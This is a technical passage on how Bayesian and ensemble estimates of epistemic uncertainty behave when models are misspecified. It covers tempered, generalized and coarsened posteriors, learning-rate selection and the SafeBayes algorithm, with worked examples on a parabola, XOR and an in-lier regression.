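In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, larger networks had lower epistemic estimates, measured by mutual information, even with the amount of data held fixed. One might expect the opposite, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. Their experiments varied the width of networks with two hidden layers and the size of the training set, using ensembles of ten networks as well as Monte Carlo dropout.

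On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, mutual information (the estimate of epistemic uncertainty) was also low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. With ten larger image-recognition networks, it rose with the amount of training data up to about a thousand images and then fell. The estimate was worse than chance at recognizing images unlike the training data, both for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot.

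The collapse at small sample sizes cannot come from the posterior concentrating on its pseudo-true value, because there is too little data for that. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests averaging as an explanation. If the predictions of single networks have variance v, then averages of M independently trained networks have variance v/M. Ten groups of 64 networks will have nearly the same average predictions, even though grouping the networks adds no information. Kirsch proposes that a wide layer may average over its units in a similar way, so that the outputs of large networks agree while their parts still differ.

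His experiments are consistent with this, though he notes that other explanations are possible. On MNIST, mutual information fell as networks got wider while accuracy stayed stable, and splitting large networks into smaller sub-models recovered some of the lost disagreement. The collapse did not always make the estimate less useful, since an estimate that is much too small can still rank inputs correctly. When he grouped 24 image classifiers into larger and larger sub-ensembles, mutual information became gradually worse at detecting unfamiliar images. But on MNIST, wider networks detected them slightly better despite their lower estimates.

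*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph-structured data, trained from different starting weights, made very similar predictions even on shifted inputs where their errors grew, so in this case their agreement hid the errors.

In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured epistemic uncertainty estimates on vision and language tasks and found that they change predictably with the size of the data set and the model. They conclude that the estimates typically remain non-negligible even with very large data sets. This is evidence against assuming that every large network already meets premise 2, but it does not show that the remaining disagreement accounts for the remaining error.

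Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the average loss of an ensemble's members, in excess of the unavoidable loss, into two parts. Pooling the members' forecasts removes the part they call visible, which comes from disagreement between members. The remaining, invisible part includes errors that all members share because of their limited size.

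Both parts shrink as models grow, and the invisible part shrinks faster. In the Delphi family of models, the fitted laws imply that ten times as many parameters reduce the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 53%. This supports a weaker version of the objection, that larger models have less invisible error, though some remains at any given size. The amount that remains depends on the unavoidable loss of predicting text, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could estimate only within a range.

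A language model's reported entropy also includes its hidden error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call a model fully calibrated if, among all contexts that receive the same forecast, each next token (a word or piece of a word) occurs as often as forecast. The average entropy of such a model equals its log-loss and therefore includes all of its error. They found that recalibrating 45 language models lowered log-loss by less than 0.34%, which suggests that these models are close to fully calibrated.

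A calibrated model can still report its own error as irreducible noise, because a model can be calibrated while ignoring most of the available information. For example, a model that predicts the overall frequency of each token in every context is perfectly calibrated, but it attributes to chance everything the context could have revealed.

### Simulations with almost no noise

In some fields people choose inflexible models because they need fast ones. A simulation of a material, for example, may evaluate its model of the forces between atoms a great many times. Swinburne and Perez fit such models to quantum-chemistry calculations. Nearly all of these models' error is model error, which neither standard estimate includes when the noise is fixed at its small true value.

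Swinburne and Perez make the parameter distribution wide enough to cover the error. Each training point has a set of parameter values that fit it exactly. As the noise goes to zero, a distribution over parameters must give some weight to each of these sets, or its log-loss grows without limit. The ordinary posterior does not, because it concentrates on a single value, and no single value fits every point. For each training point, Swinburne and Perez instead find the parameter value with the lowest overall loss among those that fit the point exactly. They then draw parameters uniformly from a box that contains all these values.

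For a parabola without noise, the best line through the point at x = 0 is y = 0, and the best lines through the two ends are y = (1 + x)/2 and y = (1 − x)/2. The box contains intercepts from 0 to 0.5 and slopes from −0.5 to 0.5, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. The predictions range from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0 and from −0.5 to 1 at x = 1, so both ranges include the true value. The variance of the predicted mean is 0.021 at x = 0 and 0.104 at the ends, whereas ordinary Bayes would give zero everywhere in the limit.

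Swinburne and Perez tested the method on a model of tungsten with 1,596 parameters, using up to about 130,000 training values and 10,000 held-out ones. The share of held-out values outside the predicted range fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training set grew. The average error implied by the box was only 23% larger than the actual one, so the ranges were not uselessly wide. For an alloy of four metals, the method slightly underestimated the largest errors.

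All of these models are linear in their parameters, so the fits through single points take little computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) applies the method to neural networks by adding a linear correction, but leaves the full development of this approach to later work.

Neural networks can have the same difficulty on nearly noise-free data. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to imitate simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. Nine of them had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, and the tenth, which had trained badly, had 6.69%. The ensemble's uncertainty bands were far too narrow. Narrow bands around wrong predictions mean that the nine networks largely shared their errors, which their similar error rates alone would not prove.

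### Transformers that imitate Bayes' rule

A network can also make Bayesian predictions without anyone computing a posterior over its weights. Suppose we train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in many sequences from different sources. The forecast with the lowest expected log-loss is the posterior predictive, which uses the earlier symbols to infer the source. A transformer that learns this forecast does Bayesian inference within a single prompt, while its weights stay fixed.

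*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that transformers come close to this ideal on tasks from their training mixture. On 1,000 test prompts, the measured gap to the exact Bayesian forecast was below 0.01. Their behavior outside the mixture is less clear. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) left misspecification to future work.

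Ferenc Huszár, one of the inventors of BALD, raises the issue in a note called *A Research Question*. Suppose we train the transformer on sequences of the symbols A and B, in each of which A has a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, and then test it on a sequence where that probability is 1/2. An even average of the two training sources would give the correct probability. Exact Bayesian inference moves away from that average, as with the two wrong coins, and loses about 0.085 bits per symbol. If the transformer has learned Bayes' rule and keeps applying it, it will make the same error, however many parameters it has.

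Huszár points out that training does not determine how a transformer handles the new sequence. It could follow Bayes' rule, do better, or produce nonsense, and its training loss would hardly change, because long balanced sequences almost never occur in training. About one training sequence in 4,500 is exactly balanced when sequences have 100 symbols, and the probability falls to about 10⁻²⁷ when they have 1,000.

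*Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses a set-up that could test this. It compares transformers with exact Bayesian inference at predicting the next symbol, using a fully specified training prior and the same test sequences for both. It also intervenes on the sources, so the comparison uses more than average loss. To answer Huszár's question, such a comparison has to include a source that the prior excludes.

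*Universal priors* (2026) gives a reason to expect a milder version of the defect on long inputs. It trained transformers to estimate many related quantities at once and tested them on longer inputs than they were trained on. The transformers' outputs closely matched a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to a power of about n/m, where n is the training length and m is the test length. This posterior gives m observations only about as much weight as n observations would normally get.

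If the same held in Huszár's example, a transformer trained on sequences of 100 symbols would raise the likelihood to the power 0.01 on a sequence of 10,000. Exact inference would typically favour one of the two wrong sources by about 100 bits of log-odds. The transformer would favour it by about 1 bit, so its forecast would stay fairly close to one half. This result depends on neither source being closer to the truth. If the true probability were 0.6, evidence for the 2/3 source would add up steadily, and even the weakened posterior would favour that source by about a million to one.

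A broader training mixture would help more directly, since a prior that covers every probability also covers 1/2. It would still leave out kinds of sources that never occurred in training. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks trained on simulated data sets to make Bayesian predictions for new ones. It separates the error caused by a wrong prior from the error in imitating Bayes' rule. Making the network larger or training it longer can reduce only the imitation error.

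## Generalized and tempered posteriors

Some remedies change Bayes' rule instead of enlarging the model. The simplest gives the data less weight, which widens the posterior and can correct intervals that are too narrow. But a wider posterior around the same wrong line does not show where the line is wrong.

### Updating beliefs with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start from a quantity of interest instead of a model of the data. A median, for example, is the θ that minimizes the expected absolute error |θ − y|, whatever distribution y has. Ordinary Bayes cannot update beliefs about the median without a model of that whole distribution. Bissiri and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss ℓ:

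p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) exp(−η Σ ℓ(θ; yᵢ))

This is the generalized posterior, and η is the learning rate. They derive it like the variational form of Bayes' rule above, by finding the distribution over θ that minimizes the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They also require that two observations lead to the same beliefs whether they arrive together or one after the other, and prove that the penalty must then be the KL divergence.

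If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the result is the tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power η. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 gives the prior. A very large η puts nearly all the weight on the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The loss alone cannot determine η, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change its minimizer. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) points out that the probability model fixes the scale of the log-likelihood in ordinary Bayes, whereas the user must choose the scale in loss-based updating. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose it, one of which is to make the loss expected from a single observation equal to the loss expected from the prior. For the mean of a population, with squared error and a normal prior, this gives η = 1/(2σ²), which turns the squared error back into a Gaussian log-likelihood.

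With log-loss, this framework targets the pseudo-true parameter. Bissiri and colleagues intend the posterior to concentrate there, as premise 1 describes, whether or not the model is correct. Choosing a different loss changes only where the posterior concentrates.

Tempering has other uses too. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that if the model is correct, any η below 1 lets one prove convergence under weaker conditions on the prior. If the model is wrong, people usually temper to correct the width of the posterior.

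### A fixed learning rate delays the collapse

In variational form, the tempered posterior is the distribution Q that minimizes

E_Q[Lₙ(θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / (ηn)

The only difference from ordinary Bayes is that ηn has replaced n. With η = 0.1, a thousand observations make the posterior about as narrow as a hundred would at η = 1. For the line fitted to the parabola with a known noise variance, the mutual information becomes

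I(y; θ | x, D) ≈ ½ ln(1 + (1 + 3x²)/(ηn))

With η = 0.01, the mutual information at x = 0 is still 0.005 nats after 10,000 observations, a hundred times the value for ordinary Bayes, but it falls to 0.00005 after a million. For XOR, it is about 1.5/(ηn) nats, which also shrinks to zero as n grows. The best line stays flat, and if the model estimates the noise variance, the estimate still approaches 0.099.

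Lowering η as the data accumulate may not prevent this either. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) call ηn the effective sample size and show that the posterior still concentrates if ηn grows fast enough. With η = 1/√n, for example, the effective sample size is √n, and the posterior narrows roughly as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). To stop the narrowing, η has to fall about as fast as 1/n.

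### Forecasts that hardly depend on η

The main theorem of McLatchie and colleagues bounds the total variation distance between the tempered posterior predictive and the plug-in forecast p(y | x, θ̂), which uses only the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. As n grows, it goes to zero for all η between two fixed positive limits, and the same bound holds across that range.

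The theorem has two assumptions. First, parameter values near θ* must give similar forecasts to θ*: the squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) must be at most a constant times the squared distance between the parameters. Second, the tempered posterior must concentrate on θ*, with exponentially little mass outside a shrinking ball, and θ̂ must converge to θ*. Neither assumption requires a correct model. The proof compares both forecasts with that of θ*. The average over the posterior approaches it because the posterior concentrates on θ*, and the plug-in forecast approaches it because θ̂ converges to θ*.

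McLatchie and colleagues illustrated this with samples from a standard normal distribution and a Gaussian model with unknown mean. They varied η from 0.01 to 100 over 1,000 simulated data sets, and the distance from the true distribution was nearly constant over most of that range. With a flat prior, they also derive the expected KL divergence from the truth to the forecast:

½ ln(1 + 1/(ηn)) + (1 + 1/n) / (2(1 + 1/(ηn))) − ½

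This gives the following values, in nats.

| Observations | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.0067 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

A repeat of the simulation used data from a Student's t distribution, whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. Again the choice of η soon stopped mattering, but the distance from the truth levelled off above zero, because no Gaussian has such tails. A linear regression in which half of the outcomes did not depend on the inputs gave similar results.

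Tempering cannot repair a forecast once the posterior has concentrated. With the noise variance fixed at 0.01, the 95% interval for the parabola is much too narrow, and after 10,000 observations, lowering η from 1 to 0.01 widens it by only about 1%.

The choice of η can matter in small samples. If the prior is centred on the true value, a small η gives better forecasts because it keeps the posterior close to the prior. A very large η can give very bad forecasts. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the first three tosses are all tails, which happens about 6% of the time. The plug-in forecast then gives heads zero probability, and any finite η would do better. In coin simulations by McLatchie and colleagues, η still made a difference in some data sets of 100 tosses.

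They also tried choosing η by cross-validation, which scores each value by how well the model predicts each observation from the others. In small samples this mostly selected either zero or infinity. In large samples many values of η scored equally well, and they conclude that finding the best one is an ill-defined problem.

Researchers call a tempered posterior "cold" if η is above 1. They have often found that cold posteriors improve the predictions of Bayesian neural networks, and they call this improvement the cold posterior effect. McLatchie and colleagues see it as an instance of the more general behaviour in their theorem, although they acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem could at most explain why a cold posterior does little harm. In their Gaussian example with a flat prior, η = 1 is the best value and η = 100 is almost as good.

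### Choosing η for coverage

A learning rate has more effect on intervals for the parameters. The posterior covariance is V⁻¹/(ηn), while the sampling covariance of the estimate θ̂ is the sandwich covariance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. With one parameter, the two are equal if η = V/J. In the earlier example, where a Gaussian model assumes a variance of 1 but the actual variance is 2, this value is 1/2, and using it raises the coverage of a 95% interval from 83% to 95%.

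Wu and Martin compare four ways of estimating η from data, including SafeBayes, which uses sequential prediction. Holmes and Walker choose η so that the information the tempered update is expected to gain from the actual data equals what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were true. Lyddon and colleagues choose η so that the posterior's Fisher information, a measure of how narrow it is, matches that of a bootstrap distribution.

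Syring and Martin calibrate coverage directly. Their algorithm draws new data sets from the observed one with replacement, computes a credible region for each, and adjusts η until 95% of the regions contain the estimate from the original data. Recomputing the posterior for each data set is slow. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) gives the observations random weights instead of resampling them, so it can reuse one set of posterior draws for many perturbed data sets. It needs new draws only when η has changed so much that the old ones represent the posterior badly.

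Other recent work has looked for a formula. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, chooses the η that brings the large-sample posterior as close as possible to a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. The measure of closeness compares the slopes of the two log-densities and depends on a weight matrix. Giving all directions equal weight leads to

η = tr(V) / tr(J)

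where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Weighting by V⁻¹ leads to η = d / tr(JV⁻¹) for d parameters, which also minimizes the KL divergence between the two distributions. The rule of Lyddon and colleagues is η = tr(VJ⁻¹V) / tr(V), and Onizuka proves that it is never smaller than the equal-weight rule. With a single parameter, all three reduce to V/J.

### Why one number cannot correct a matrix

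With several parameters, each may need a different η. For the line fitted to the parabola, with the noise variance fixed at 0.099, the intercept's posterior already has the correct width, so the intercept needs η = 1. The slope's posterior is too narrow, so the slope needs η = 0.66. If the noise variance is also a parameter, it needs an η of about 1.5. Each of the formulas above gives a compromise between the η values for the intercept and the slope.

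| Rule | η | 95% interval contains the pseudo-true intercept | 95% interval contains the pseudo-true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 95% | 89% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 0.92 | 96% | 90% |
| Onizuka, equal weights | 0.89 | 96% | 91% |
| Onizuka, weighted by V⁻¹ | 0.80 | 97% | 93% |

Sugasawa calibrates the average coverage over all parameters and warns that this does not ensure the right coverage for each parameter. For the line, an average coverage of 95% requires η of about 0.79, which makes the intercept's interval too wide and the slope's too narrow.

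Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, state that in general a single η can match the two covariance matrices only if J is proportional to V. They therefore use a matrix to rescale each tempered posterior draw's deviation from the estimate by different amounts in different directions, extending a method that Shaby proposed in 2014. For the line with η = 1, the correction multiplies deviations in the slope by 1.23 and leaves those in the intercept unchanged. With η = 0.01, the uncorrected draws are ten times as widely spread, and the factors become 0.123 for the slope and 0.1 for the intercept. The corrected distribution is the same in both cases, and Tamano and Tomo prove that in large samples it does not depend on η within any fixed range.

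Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, construct a posterior that needs no learning rate. They start from equations that the best-fitting parameter must satisfy on average over the data. For each candidate θ, they reweight the observations as little as needed for θ to satisfy these equations, and they give θ less posterior probability the more uneven the weights have to be. In large samples, the width of this posterior automatically matches the sampling error.

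### Coverage of the wrong value

All these methods calibrate intervals for the parameter value that minimizes the expected loss. At x = 0, the line's predicted mean is its intercept, whose pseudo-true value is 1/3. The 95% interval from ordinary Bayes already contains 1/3 in about 95% of large samples, but it almost never contains the true mean, 0. Better calibration for 1/3 would not bring the interval closer to 0.

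In Wu and Martin's linear regression simulations, the model had the correct mean and only its assumptions about the noise were wrong, so the pseudo-true coefficients were the true ones. With heavy-tailed noise, all four methods they compared came close to 95% coverage. When the noise varied strongly with one of the inputs, only Syring and Martin's bootstrap calibration came reliably close to 95%.

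Wu and Martin also used a logistic regression to estimate a medical threshold, the improvement in a diagnostic measure above which patients are more likely than not to say that a treatment helped. The true probabilities did not follow a logistic curve. In the mildest of three settings, coverage was reasonable at first but got worse as the sample grew, which they attribute to bias from the wrong model. More data narrows an interval without moving its centre towards the true threshold. In the two more severe settings, all four methods performed poorly.

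Wu and Martin solved this problem by changing the loss. They built a generalized posterior directly for the threshold, and their loss was the share of patients that a threshold misclassifies. The true threshold minimizes this loss whatever the shape of the curve, so the pseudo-true value is the true value. With bootstrap calibration, the intervals had the intended coverage at every sample size. This is the use that Bissiri and colleagues had in mind, and it works when the user can name the quantity of interest and find a loss that this quantity minimizes. It does not help someone who wants the whole curve, because no straight line can reproduce the parabola.

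### A check that cannot choose η

In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check, which simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Their p-value is the probability that the simulated data have a lower log-likelihood than the real data, so a small value indicates a poor fit. They select the smallest η for which the p-value is at least 0.1. The method gave promising results on a complex model of how word meanings change.

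*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) shows that the check fails to identify the rate for linear regression with Gaussian noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the p-value depends on the data only through the squared residuals of the least-squares line. Tempering does not move that line, so the p-value is the same for every η. For the parabola with the variance fixed at 0.01 and 100 observations, the squared residuals add up to nearly ten times what a correct model would give. The p-value is practically zero, so the check detects the misfit but rejects every η.

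If the model estimates the noise variance with the standard uninformative prior, the p-value depends only on the sample size, the number of coefficients and η. The size of the residuals cancels because the fitted variance scales with it. A line fitted to a parabola therefore gets exactly the same p-value as a line fitted to data from a straight line. This diagnostic illustrates premise 3, since comparing log-likelihoods does not reveal the error once the fitted variance has absorbed it.

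The method's choice of η then does not depend on the data and is usually the smallest candidate value. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, that value was 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1. An informative prior makes the p-value depend on the data again, but Le attributes this to conflict between the prior and the data, not to detection of a wrong model.

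### Tempering the forecast as well

Since tempering the posterior hardly affects forecasts in large samples, Wu and Martin proposed tempering the forecast too, in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021). Their twice-tempered predictive is

∫ p(y | x, θ)^η p_η(θ | D) dθ

rescaled so that the total probability is one. Their algorithm estimates how often outcomes fall below an upper prediction limit and tunes η until the rate is correct.

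As in the derivation of the identity between entropy and log-loss, this changes the variance of a Gaussian forecast from s² to s²/η. With s² fixed at 0.01, the line's 95% interval for the parabola has the right coverage if η is about 0.11, and it then extends 0.58 in each direction, like the conformal interval. Each single forecast now has a variance of about 0.088, nearly nine times the true noise variance. The total uncertainty has improved because the aleatoric estimate now includes the model error, as it does when the model fits the noise variance itself.

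### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, make η fall with the sample size so that the posterior never concentrates. They imagine that the model did generate some ideal data, but that someone observed a slightly corrupted version. It would then be wrong to condition on the observed data exactly. They condition instead on the ideal data lying within some distance R of the observed data, where the distance is a KL divergence. Because nobody knows R, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The result is the coarsened posterior, and it is approximately a tempered posterior with

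η = α/(α + n)

The effective sample size ηn is then αn/(α + n), which stays below α however large n is. When n is much smaller than α, the method is almost the same as ordinary Bayes.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the coarsened posterior with a test of whether a coin is fair. They set α = 1,250 to tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about 0.02. If the observed tosses behave like those of a coin whose probability of heads is 0.51, the ordinary posterior eventually rules out fairness, but the coarsened posterior continues to favour it. If that probability is 0.56, both posteriors reject fairness given enough tosses.

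They also tested the coarsened posterior on a mild version of the parabola problem. The outcome depended on one input through the slightly curved function x + x²/16, and the linear model could also use four other inputs correlated with the first. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior gave weight to irrelevant inputs, which together approximated the curve, whereas the coarsened posterior kept favouring the correct number of coefficients. With 10,000 observations, all of the coarsened posterior's 95% intervals contained the intended coefficients, while three of the ordinary posterior's intervals missed by a wide margin. However, the coarsened posterior's interval for the most important coefficient was unnecessarily wide.

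In that experiment α was 50. Miller and Dunson set α to 2σ²/δ², where σ² is the noise variance and δ is the typical error of the predicted mean, and they knew both because they had generated the data. With α = 50, the mutual information for the line fitted to our parabola, with known noise variance, approaches

½ ln(1 + (1 + 3x²)/50)

instead of zero. Premise 2 therefore fails, and the epistemic estimate stays positive forever. However, like the formula for ordinary Bayes, the limit does not depend on the outcomes. At x = 0, where the predicted mean is wrong by 1/3, it is 0.010 nats. At x = 0.577, where the predicted mean is right, it is 0.020 nats.

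A value of 50 is too high for an error this large. With the true noise variance of 0.01 and a mean squared model error of 0.089, the rule for α gives an effective sample size of about 0.22 observations. With a flat prior and the noise variance fixed at 0.01, the variance of the predicted mean averages 0.089 over all inputs, which equals the mean squared model error, although the variance is still wrong at individual inputs.

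| Input | Squared model error | Mutual information, α = 50 | Variance of the predicted mean, α = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| x = ±0.58 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.089 |
| x = ±1 | 0.444 | 0.038 | 0.178 |

The error is largest at the ends, and both estimates are also highest there, but only because the ends are furthest from the average input. An active learner using either estimate would again measure only at the ends.

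For XOR with α = 50, the mutual information settles at about 0.04 bits for all four inputs, the same value that labels from fair coin flips would produce. The earlier rule stops collecting labels when the mutual information falls below 0.001 bits, so here it would never stop.

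## SafeBayes and the case where the posterior does not concentrate

Premise 1 describes what happens with unlimited data, and some misspecified models need a lot of data to approach that limit. In a regression constructed by Grünwald and van Ommen, the posterior favours badly wrong coefficients for about the first hundred observations, even though the model contains the correct mean. They fix this with SafeBayes, which uses the data to choose the learning rate of a tempered posterior. SafeBayes penalizes disagreement between parameter values, so it doesn't make model error visible in the epistemic estimate.

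### A regression with too many easy points

Each observation in the experiment starts with the toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the outcome and all the inputs are exactly zero. If it lands heads, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is

y = 0.1 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1/20. There are 50 candidate inputs, so 46 of them are irrelevant. The model averages over linear regressions that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50. Each regression has an unknown noise variance that is the same for all observations.

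The model's only wrong assumption is that the noise is constant. The closest distribution in the model has the four correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. The points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression function, so Grünwald and van Ommen call them "in-liers" and note that one would expect them to make learning easier.

Ordinary Bayes put most of its weight on regressions with many irrelevant inputs. Until about 100 observations, its expected squared error was about three times the lowest possible. It was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. In a control experiment, all observations had noise with variance 1/40, so the model was correct, and ordinary Bayes did very well.

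With 100 candidate inputs instead of 50, ordinary Bayes took much longer to recover from the easy points, while in the control experiment the extra inputs made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs the posterior might never recover, but they stress that their experiments only suggest this and do not prove it, since any simulation has finitely many inputs and observations. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that such a permanent failure occurs in a more artificial classification problem. For any finite number of inputs, a known theorem implies that the posterior eventually concentrates on the closest distribution, so premise 1 holds in the limit but can mislead at realistic sample sizes.

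The problem got smaller when only a quarter of the points were easy, or when the easy points had some spread of their own. When the four true coefficients were ten times larger, all methods found the correct model shortly after 50 observations.

### Why the easy points do harm

An easy point, which lies exactly on the regression function, has a higher log-density when the assumed noise variance is smaller. Lowering the variance from 1/40 to 1/400 raises the log-density of each easy point by ½ ln 10, or 1.15 nats, which is about 58 nats for 50 points. The correct regression can't use such a small variance, because its errors on the other observations are too large. A regression with 50 inputs can pass close to all of those observations as long as there are fewer than about 50 of them, which is the case until roughly the hundredth observation. Its coefficients then fit noise, but its small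 variance raises the log-density of every easy point.

Averaging over the posterior increases the advantage because it lets the forecast's variance change with the inputs, which no single regression in the model can do. At the easy points, where all inputs are zero, the variance is low because only the intercept matters and those points determine it precisely. At other inputs, uncertainty about the coefficients spreads out the predicted means and makes the variance high.

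Grünwald and van Ommen plotted this variance for a related example with one-input polynomials. After 50 observations, it was far below the pseudo-true noise variance when the input was zero, but on average only slightly below it elsewhere. The model assumes the same noise variance at every input, so the aleatoric estimate was also far too low, and much of the uncertainty away from zero must have been disagreement about the mean. Misspecification here had the opposite effect from the one in premise 3, because the epistemic estimate included real noise.

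### Benign and bad misspecification

The experiment seems to contradict a theorem by Barron, which limits the total log-loss of ordinary Bayesian forecasts even when the model is wrong. In this regression, their total log-loss over n observations can exceed that of the best single distribution by only about 3 ln n nats plus a constant, on average. For a single regression with a suitable noise variance, near-optimal log-loss implies near-optimal squared error, so one might expect Bayesian forecasts to have a low squared error too.

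That inference fails because the Bayesian forecast is an average of many regressions and may not resemble any of them. The average can beat them all only if the model is not convex. A model is convex if every average of its forecasts is also one of its forecasts. The set of all coin biases from 0.2 to 0.8 is convex, but the set containing only 0.2 and 0.8 is not. Gaussian regression isn't convex either, because an average of two Gaussians with different means is not a Gaussian. Making it convex would require allowing every mixture of Gaussians, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

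On XOR, no single logistic regression without an interaction term has a log-loss below 1 bit, but an average of four such regressions can reach about 0.415 bits. Each of the four has large weights and classifies three of the four input combinations correctly with near certainty, and each gets a different combination wrong. Their average therefore gives the correct label a probability of about 3/4 for every combination. On its own, each of the four has a much higher log-loss than the best single regression, because it gives the correct label a probability near 0 for one combination.

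Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign if the distribution in the model closest to the true one would still be the closest after adding all averages of the model's distributions. Any learning rate below 1 then works under weak conditions. Misspecification is bad if, over a range of sample sizes, the Bayesian forecast is likely to be very different from every distribution in the model. This is possible, but not certain, when the model is not convex. In the XOR example, the posterior over three weights concentrates quickly on zero and never forms the better average. The in-lier regression has enough inputs for its posterior to form such an average and keep it for a hundred observations.

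### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen define hypercompression as the posterior favouring distributions that are much further from the truth than their average is. The name comes from data compression, where a lower log-loss means a shorter code.

If the model were correct, the averaged forecast would almost never beat the true distribution by a wide margin. Suppose the data come from p(D | θ), and let p(D) be the probability that the Bayesian average gives to all the data together. The expected value of the ratio p(D) / p(D | θ) is then

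Σ p(D | θ) × p(D) / p(D | θ) = Σ p(D) = 1

where the sum runs over all possible data sets. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of 1 exceeds e^K with probability at most e^(−K). This gives

probability that the average beats θ by at least K nats ≤ e^(−K)

In one run of the in-lier experiment, the total log-loss of the Bayesian forecasts after 90 observations was about 30 nats lower than that of the best single distribution. If that distribution had generated the data, the probability of such a lead would have been at most e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. The lead is therefore overwhelming evidence that the model is wrong, even though it means the forecasts were unusually good.

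Ordinary Bayes is the right method here for someone who cares only about log-loss, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend it in that case. But it gets the predicted mean and the model's estimate of its own squared error wrong. Both would have been right if the posterior had concentrated on the closest distribution.

### The algorithm

In *The Safe Bayesian* (2012), Grünwald proposed a four-step algorithm that chooses the learning rate by how well single parameter values drawn from the posterior predict each new observation.

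1. Choose a grid of learning rates. The in-lier experiment used 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each η on the grid, go through the observations in order. Before observation i, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations.
3. Score observation i by the average log-loss of the parameter values under that posterior, E[−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]. This is the expected loss from drawing one θ at random and using its forecast.
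4. Add up the scores for each η and choose the η with the lowest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

The chosen η is then used to compute the tempered posterior for the whole data set. In most runs of the in-lier experiment, η was close to 0.4 after 100 observations, and the posterior quickly dropped the irrelevant inputs and predicted well. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach a given squared error, as expected when half of the points carry almost no information.

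A smaller η makes the posterior concentrate better because it gives the data less weight relative to the prior, which penalizes extra inputs and large coefficients. The apparent gain from fitting the noise is then too small to outweigh this penalty.

### The mixability gap

An ordinary Bayesian would instead score η by the log-loss of the averaged forecast. For η = 1, these losses add up to −log p(D), so the model or prior with the lowest total is the one that gives the data the highest probability. SafeBayes differs only in taking the logarithm of the forecast for each parameter value before averaging, rather than after.

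Because the function −log is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

E[−log p(y | x, θ)] ≥ −log E[p(y | x, θ)]

The mixability gap is the difference between the average loss of the individual parameter values, weighted by the posterior, and the loss of their averaged prediction. It is zero only if all parameter values with posterior weight give the observed outcome the same probability. In the model that allows only coin biases of 0.2 and 0.8, if both have a posterior probability of one half and the coin lands heads, the average loss is 1.32 bits and the loss of the averaged prediction is 1 bit, so the gap is 0.32 bits. Once one bias has 99% of the posterior weight, the gap for a fair coin averages only 0.016 bits.

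The gap is closely related to the epistemic estimate. If outcomes followed the posterior predictive p̄, the expected gap would be E[KL(p̄ ‖ p_θ)], which is the formula for mutual information with the two distributions exchanged. The SafeBayes score can therefore be written as

SafeBayes score = log-loss of the averaged forecast + mixability gap

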